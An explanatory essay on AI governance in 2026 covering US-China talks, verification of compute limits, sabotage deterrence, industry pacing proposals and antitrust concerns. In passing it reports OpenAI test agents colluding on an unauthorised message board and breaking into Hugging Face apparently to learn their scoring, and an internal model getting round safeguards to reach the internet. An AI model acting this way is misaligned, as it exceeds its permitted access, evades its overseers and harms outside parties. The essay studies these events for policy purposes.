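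The published terms do not limit the capabilities of AI systems, the computing power behind them or the speed of development, and they provide for no inspections or penalties. The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules, with talks with the United States alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

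Even so, a warning channel could prevent a disaster. If an AI agent escapes from an American company and attacks Chinese networks, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident and not an act of war. But the channel gives neither side a reason to slow down.

### What happened in November

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the new dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

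Trump and Xi met on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the promised round of the dialogue took place. A caption in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next dialogue as due that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place or published any results. A week before the Caixin article, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

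The Shenzhen meeting produced a promise about weapons, at least in the American account. Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi had also agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026).

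The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention a military pledge or joint rules. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Until China confirms the pledge, it is best treated as one side's account of the conversation.

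### Rivalry over models and chips

On 8 September, less than three weeks before the announcement in Washington, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, a cheap way to copy some of its ability. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one cause among several.

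If the American official is right, the United States has more control over the speed of the race than it seems to, because Chinese companies that learn from American models would also slow down when those models stopped improving. But the dispute makes inspections harder to arrange, since American companies that suspect Chinese rivals of copying them will not want Chinese inspectors in their laboratories.

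On 16 October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, some related to models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, though foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

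Export licensing rules for advanced models could help the two countries restrain each other as well as compete. To issue licenses, a government has to find out which models its companies have, and it would need the same information to enforce a limit at home.

The United States tightened its chip controls on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi. The new measures also covered data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy under licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China tried to build its own supply chain. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the truce between the two countries.

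### How each leadership speaks of the danger

At the White House in September, Xi said that on AI the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should jointly prevent misuse, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). In the same account, Trump says that AI bears on the future of humanity. But during that visit Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent has called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

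In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

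The Qiushi essay is modest evidence that some people near the Chinese leadership see a loss of control over AI as a danger to China itself. In the race models, that belief can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Party officials are Qiushi's main readers, so it would be odd to publish the warning there only to impress foreigners. But the essay is not a policy, and a government that wants the United Nations to write the rules for AI has a reason to stress how badly the world needs them.

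### Can either country afford to slow down?

Each government has serious reasons not to agree to a slowdown. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making advanced chips. If he is right, the American advantage will shrink as Chinese factories improve, and a slowdown would use up the years when it is worth most. China would be accepting second place in a technology that may decide future wars, on terms favourable to a country that refuses to sell it the best chips. Both countries need strong models to find flaws in their own software before an enemy does. Both would give up medical and economic benefits during a slowdown, and neither could be sure the other had no secret programme.

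Most of these reasons count against slowing down alone. If both countries slow down, the result depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If both halve their speed, China needs twelve months to reach the present American level, and the gap in capability stays the same. If both stop where they are, the American lead becomes permanent. If both agree never to go beyond some fixed level, China eventually reaches it and the lead disappears. We should therefore expect the United States to prefer a speed limit or a freeze and China to prefer a ceiling. They can disagree strongly about which limit to adopt even if any of the three would leave both better off than no limit.

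The two rivals also have some advantages that most enemies lack. Only a few companies in each country can train the most advanced models. Both governments have power over these companies, which depend on chips from a very small number of factories. The leader can lose some time and still be ahead, which is why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies could give up part of their lead to work on safety. Hostile states have also agreed to limit their most important weapons before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missile launchers and missile defences while still fighting each other's allies, and they relied on satellites to check compliance.

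The case for restraint is convincing only for the largest and most dangerous systems. Katzke and Futerman think a narrow limit of this kind is feasible, but even that would need an equivalent of those satellites.

### What could inspectors check?

Most proposals begin with computing power because it requires space and electricity. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40 percent of that. At the lower rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. A data center that size is hard to hide from satellites, but satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

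To close that gap, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that chips record occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots from a sample of chips matched those records. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

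Sampling works well for large violations. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them for a forbidden run. If every chip keeps accurate records, inspectors who check 100 at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 29,000. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same result to a sixth each year, then after two years the run needs only about 800 chips, and the same inspection has an 8 percent chance of finding one. Inspectors would have to check about 3,700 chips to restore the 95 percent chance. Any limit on computing power therefore has to tighten as algorithms improve, and inspectors have to check more chips.

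| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres and roughly how hard they are working | What the chips are computing |
| Records of chip production and sales | How many advanced chips each country should have | Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad |
| Inspections and interviews with staff | Differences between the declared work and the real work | Sites that nobody has declared |
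| Monitoring devices in or beside chips | Whether the work follows agreed rules | Chips without devices, and skilful tampering |
| Tests by outside evaluators | Dangerous abilities in the models they receive | Hidden models, and abilities that a model conceals |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining several verification methods that can fail independently, because each one misses something. Of its six layers of verification, one uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips, but that engineers still had to build or thoroughly test some of the technology.

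Inspectors have much less to work with once a model exists. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so a copy fits on a portable drive. A better training method may exist only in a few people's heads. The military pledge would be even harder to verify. Software settings and orders determine whether a human must approve a strike, and an army can change both in minutes. An officer who approves every recommendation in a few seconds also meets the wording of the pledge while exercising little control.

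With present methods, the two countries could probably detect huge new data centres and might be able to enforce a limit on building them. They could not reliably detect a small secret project or a breakthrough in algorithms. Even so, they may be able to restrain each other if both fear the outcome of the race, as Katzke and Futerman argued.

### The threat of sabotage

Some strategists prefer deterrence to inspections. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply,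 and finally bomb the data centres. A government that expects this has little reason to spend a fortune on a system it could never finish. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position, since data centres are easy targets. A later proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), also relies on the threat of sabotage.

Threatening to attack a rival's AI project requires neither trust nor a treaty, but it is hard to decide when to carry out the threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would lose 100 if its rival achieved dominance, and that an attack has a 60 percent chance of preventing this. The attack also has a 20 percent chance of starting a war in which the state would lose 200, an expected loss of 40. If *P* is the probability that the rival's project will succeed if left alone, the attack prevents an expected loss of 60*P*, so it is worthwhile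 only when *P* is above two thirds. Until *P* reaches that level, the threat is a bluff and the rival may well keep building, but once *P* exceeds it, attacking another nuclear power begins to look sensible.

Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger, because everyone would know if a state had launched its missiles. AI progress is gradual, and governments will estimate *P* differently. A state may attack a project that would have failed anyway, or wait too long because it thinks it has another year. Its rival has a strong incentive to bury or scatter its data centres, which would make inspections harder and might tempt an enemy to attack before the work was complete. Sabotage may achieve little if engineers have kept copies of the model elsewhere.

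To reduce these dangers, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states make clear how they would escalate, and that they build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These are sensible precautions, but *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, doubts that the resulting standoff would be stable. Secret sabotage would also undermine the incident channel, because a government whose AI system had suddenly failed would have to wonder whether the rival offering to help had caused it.

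Sabotage remains possible even if no one adopts it as a strategy, which gives both governments a reason to prefer an agreement. A state that lets inspectors see that it is not close to dominance lowers its rival's estimate of *P*, and therefore the chance of an attack.

### Does agreement have to wait for a disaster?

Chatham House, a London think tank, has argued that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically possible only when the harm from inaction is too great. It argues that better summits and clearer principles cannot overcome the rivalry between the main players, but that a crisis can, because it shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who would block them. Its main examples of such crises are the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the 2008 financial crisis. It accepts that limited cooperation in narrow areas is possible before then.

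Chernobyl fits the claim well. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union admitted it only after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. On 26 September, governments adopted a treaty that obliges states to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. Both superpowers signed it. Governments could move so quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on such reporting in 1985. But the treaty does not limit anyone's reactors. A broader Convention on Nuclear Safety followed only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, with no penalties for poor safety.

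The 2008 financial crisis led to stricter rules but not to a binding treaty. In 2010 an international committee of bank supervisors agreed to raise the minimum for banks' safest form of capital from 2 to 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, plus a further buffer. These standards have no legal force until each country writes them into its own law, and some countries have taken more than a decade to do so. The governments involved were also mostly trading partners with a common interest in saving the same banks, so their response to the crisis is a poor guide to what military rivals would do.

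Other cases count against the claim. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, although nobody had yet done so, which shows that rivals can make a binding promise before a disaster. It helped that neither expected to gain much from such weapons. A disaster also does not always lead rivals to cooperate. Covid-19 killed millions of people and left Washington and Beijing blaming each other. The members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until 2025, and the United States took no part.

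The summer of 2026 was a small test with AI itself. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and by the end of September the United States and China had agreed to set up their incident channel. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the summer's incidents helped. Like the first response to Chernobyl, the agreement covers warnings and does not restrict the technology, but it is much weaker because it does not define what a government has to report. Chatham House could reply that the summer's damage was too small to count as a crisis. That may be true, but unless someone specifies in advance how large a crisis has to be, no failure to agree can count against the theory.

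A larger AI disaster might also drive the two countries further apart. Radiation drifting over Sweden could be traced to a Soviet reactor, but a cyberattack by an escaped AI system might look like a deliberate attack by the country it came from. Bessent already treats the harmful use of Chinese models as a reason for the United States to stay ahead. Chatham House itself warns that crises do not reliably produce good governance, and that the quality of the result depends on preparation. For the United States and China, preparing would mean agreeing now on what counts as a serious loss of control and how soon each must report one. The nuclear agency's guidelines had begun to do this for reactors a year before Chernobyl.

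## Can competing AI companies slow down together?

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly backed a rival's proposal that the whole industry slow down. They agreed in principle in less than a day and gave up nothing by doing so, but they would lose customers and money if they slowed down. A court might also treat a joint promise to slow down as a cartel agreement.

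### Why competition weakens care

In most industries, companies have three outside reasons to make safe products: customers avoid dangerous ones, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that all three are weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a system that its own developers do not fully understand. An accident may hurt people who never bought the product, or cost more than the company could pay. Regulators struggle to keep up, and companies can move abroad.

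Competition weakens these reasons further. A company that cuts its testing to release sooner improves its place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so its rivals have reason to cut too. If they all do, they may end up in the same order but with more dangerous products. Drug companies also like to be first, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation and lawsuits make them pay for unsafe drugs.

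The argument depends on companies gaining an advantage by being first. Askell and colleagues accept that latecomers often do better because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. When speed is worth less, a company gains less by being careless.

### Five factors that help

Suppose a company expects its rival to be careful with probability *p*. Its payoff is *a* if both are careful, *b* if it is careful alone, *c* if only the rival is careful, and *d* if neither is. Being careful is the better choice when

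*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this inequality:

- High trust: *p* is high.
- Shared upside: joint care is worth a lot, so *a* is high.
- Low exposure: being careful alone costs little, so *b* is not much worse than the alternatives.
- Low advantage: exploiting a careful rival brings little gain, so *c* is low.
- Shared downside: joint carelessness is bad for everyone, so *d* is low.

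With invented payoffs of 10, 2, 9 and 5 for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, a company should be careful only if *p* is above 75 percent. Adding 2 to *a* or *b*, or taking 2 from *c* or *d*, lowers that figure to 50 percent. But if *c* were 11, exploiting a careful rival would bring a higher payoff than joint care, and no amount of trust would make being careful the better choice.

Trust and payoffs also affect each other. A company that shows it is being careful gives its rival a reason to do the same, while a visible breach can lead to growing distrust on both sides. Because "careful" has no sharp boundary, companies can disagree in good faith about whether one of them has broken its word.

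### From Hugging Face to a call for restraint

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many worked together to break into Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

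Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the incident alarmed rivals because their own agents might do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His second reason to slow down was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI.

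His essay, published on 12 September, proposed three steps. First, every frontier AI company would admit embedded evaluators from organisations such as METR, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, they would coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as the parties could verify it. Amodei did not propose to stop training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

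*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to all three, had dissented two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Employees of frontier companies have also called for pacing in an open letter.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He also announced that Anthropic would begin training its next generation of models in January instead of November. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits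 on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going beyond each limit.

### Promises, commitments and checks

Most of what the companies have offered is voluntary, and outsiders can check only some of it.

| Step | How firm it is | What outsiders can check |
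|---|---|---|
| Endorsements by Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Statements of support | Nothing |
| Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks | Voluntary | Little, unless an evaluator confirms it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | An experiment | Little, unless an evaluator confirms it |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases of new frontier models | Lasts until its filters against misuse improve | Whether a new model goes on sale |
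| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Arrangements with named organisations | Reports, after any redactions |
| OpenAI's capability limits | A proposal to other companies | Figures that each company measures for itself |

Some of these steps require the companies to give something up. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. It had already moved dozens. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's own delay. Nobody outside Anthropic can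 tell how ready it was to start in November, so it is hard to judge how much of its six-week delay is a sacrifice.

Google DeepMind's endorsement has produced less visible restraint. Constantin reports that on 29 November, eleven weeks after Hassabis supported pacing, the company credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini model. Amodei wants to slow this kind of progress.

Embedded evaluators are the most substantial commitment so far, though the terms differ between companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says six METR staff get employee-like access and compares them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and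 Goodfire as evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

A METR review from October shows why access to unpublished evidence matters. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

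Evaluators can discover that a company has broken a promise, but they cannot punish the company. The political scientist Dave Karpf raises this objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that bank supervisors have an effect because serious government penalties back them. Similarly, Askell and colleagues report that the American nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, perhaps because a government regulator monitors the nuclear body and can impose real sanctions.

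### How much time would the new steps buy?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a good measure of what Anthropic gives up by delaying, but not of how much the public benefits. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the public benefit with the group's model of AI progress, comparing steps by how far they postpone two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

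| Step | Median delay to automated AI research | Median delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this effect and says the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain. Even so, the estimates suggest that an inexpensive rule about how a company uses its new models may achieve more than a visible delay in training one.

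Even the longer wait falls far short of what Lifland considers necessary. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, so it would require an international agreement. Amodei writes as if much of the reduction were possible within the United States. They disagree mostly about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and no arrangement between companies can resolve that.

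### The five factors in 2026

The risks that AI companies share have grown most. An attack by one company's agents can bring suspicion and new rules on every company. Parekh recalls that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. A company can therefore lose sales because of a rival's accident as well as its own.

The shared upside is also larger than in 2019, if Amodei is right that researchers could now make good use of extra time. But much of that benefit would go to the public rather than the companies.

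Low exposure is harder to find. According to Lotz, both Anthropic and OpenAI admit that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Rivals are only months behind, so a company that waits alone can lose its lead. Askell and colleagues expected such close races to make cooperation harder. Customers can also switch to cheap Chinese models that anyone can download if American models stop improving.

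The advantage from cheating is probably growing too. If a company's newest model speeds up its research, using that model a few weeks before a rival does gives the company a lead that helps it gain the next one. A waiting period limits this advantage, but only if every serious competitor observes it.

The leaders of competing AI companies know one another well but may not trust one another. Amodei and several of his co-founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk has sued OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could help. METR has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and might one day confirm to each company that the other is keeping a promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, early warning of a breach can make pacing last even without a contract.

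On this evidence, the companies have reason to want a slowdown but also to fear going first. A law that bound them all would reduce the advantage careless companies have over careful ones, which is probably why Amodei has turned to Congress.

### What exactly would a limit measure?

A capability limit requires a measurement that rivals can compare. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Suppose a model reads *N* pieces of text, each a word or part of one, and gives the piece that actually comes next a probability *pᵢ*. Its loss is

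*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Under Pachocki's plan, each company would commit not to go below a given perplexity level until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a particular milestone. He published OpenAI's results, although he acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the disclosure and thought perplexity was a good candidate for tracking progress.

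In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December and published the company's results too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to work on shared measures but saw three problems with a limit on loss. Loss describes a model after its first stage of training, when it has learned only to predict text. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for doing tasks well and adds much of its useful ability. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable, push companies to do more reinforcement learning, and be easy to game. For example, a company near the limit could leave text like that used in the test out of its training data, so that the model's score understated its ability.

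Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares open weight models, which anyone can download, using an index that combines many tests. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the frontier of open weight models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, and would probably slow it less than that because companies would put more effort into the methods it did not cover. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies at all.

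The older alternative, a limit on the computation used in training, can miss models that advance the frontier. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A threshold at that level, the size of the training run in the earlier inspection example, would have missed them. A waiting period avoids some of these difficulties because it limits what a company does with a new model, but someone still has to decide which models count as new and more capable.

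### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

Some collective action problems between companies are good for everyone else. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which sellers want to end and buyers want to continue. Competition law exists to stop sellers from ending it. The US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade", and an agreement between AI companies to delay better models would deprive customers of a better product. Felstead raised this problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026), after Anthropic had suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

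Courts condemn price-fixing without considering the reasons for it, but judge many other agreements by their effects on competition. Safety is a weak defence under either approach. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had forbidden its members to compete on price because cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that companies could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful, and that they should take such arguments to Congress. The government has also challenged rivals for slowing technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution, and they settled by promising not to conspire in this way.

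Unlike the carmakers' agreement, which delayed a safeguard, an AI agreement would delay a danger. But a judge would have to decide whether a particular delay held back a safeguard or a danger, and companies that lose private antitrust suits pay three times the plaintiff's losses.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs in such cases have had to offer facts that suggest a real agreement, because companies may lawfully do the same thing for separate reasons. One essay and three public endorsements of it are weak evidence of an agreement. Minutes of a meeting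 at which the four companies had set a release schedule would be much stronger evidence.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most experts are unconvinced that a waiver is needed. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question about this opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the companies' request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks without a waiver.

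In the meantime, companies can lawfully slow down individually and publish the evidence, or share safety research. They can also lobby together for a law that slows them all, because American courts protect joint appeals to government even when the companies stand to gain. The common evaluator is legally less certain. A METR report that both companies read is unlikely to cause trouble, but courts have treated someone who passes plans between rivals as part of a conspiracy.

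Antitrust guidance would help companies share information, because their main problem there is uncertainty about what the law allows. It would not be enough for a binding limit on the speed of AI development, which is close to the kind of agreement that antitrust law exists to prevent. Congress would have to grant an exemption for such an agreement or impose the limit itself. Imposing the limit is safer for the public, since companies allowed to agree on speed might also agree on prices.

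### The charge of regulatory capture

Several critics think the companies want that law because it would serve them rather than restrain them, a problem known as regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of damaging start-ups. *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, argues more generally that heavy regulation protects large incumbents from small challengers. Amodei wants to let the government block models that fail safety tests, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares him to a maker of patented drugs who designs an approval process so expensive that cheap generic copies never reach the market.

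Fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.1 percent of sales from a company that sells $50 billion and half from one that sells $100 million. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the large American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage.

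Critics on the left make different accusations. In *The Real AI Fight* (2023), the writer Cory Doctorow argued that people who fear all-powerful AI and people who long for it share a belief that flatters the companies selling it, and that their quarrel distracts from the harm AI already does. After the summer of 2026, it is hard to dismiss loss of control as advertising, though Doctorow's point about present harms does not depend on that. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But he objects that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the sale. Karpf concludes that the industry cannot restrain itself.

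Amodei acknowledges that people accuse him of hype and regulatory capture. He answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and that its example improves the rest of the industry. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He concedes that it works best for the leading company and that staying ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this strategy is a bad bargain if even Anthropic's standards are far too low, since rivals copy its speed as well as its caution.

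Some of the evidence fits the capture theory poorly. Amodei wants a federal law that leaves states free to go further in most areas and keeps companies that comply with it liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking to use the law for its own protection would ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. His proposed power to block models would also cover training and use inside Anthropic, which customers never see. His work on AI risks dates back to 2016, long before Chinese models threatened anyone's profits. The share sale that troubles Karpf is weak evidence either way, because a sincere believer in leading by example would also need the money.

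We will learn more about Anthropic's motives from its future conduct. If a rival releases a much stronger model in December and Anthropic keeps to its delay, it will accept a loss that a company interested only in hampering others would avoid. It would also be evidence against the capture theory if Anthropic kept supporting a bill after Congress had exempted small developers, or let METR publish a damaging report with few redactions. The theory would gain support if the company stopped opposing efforts to override state laws, or favoured rules that hit downloadable models harder than equally dangerous ones sold through a website. Motives can be mixed, and a self-interested company may still ask for a good law. Legislators can deal with much of the problem by basing the threshold on a model's danger and having someone other than the companies draft the tests.

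### What happens when prevention fails?

All these proposals aim to prevent an accident. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) found that the companies' published safety policies contain very little about what to do after one. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind specify which dangerous abilities will trigger stricter safeguards and when the company will hold back a model, but not how companies, cloud providers and governments would act together if a model copied itself out of its developer's control, or if an attack on computer networks disabled a biological laboratory's safety systems. The people in charge might discuss these questions with one another for the first time during the crisis.

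Such a crisis could happen even with very good prevention. If safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous failures and 100 occur, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through.

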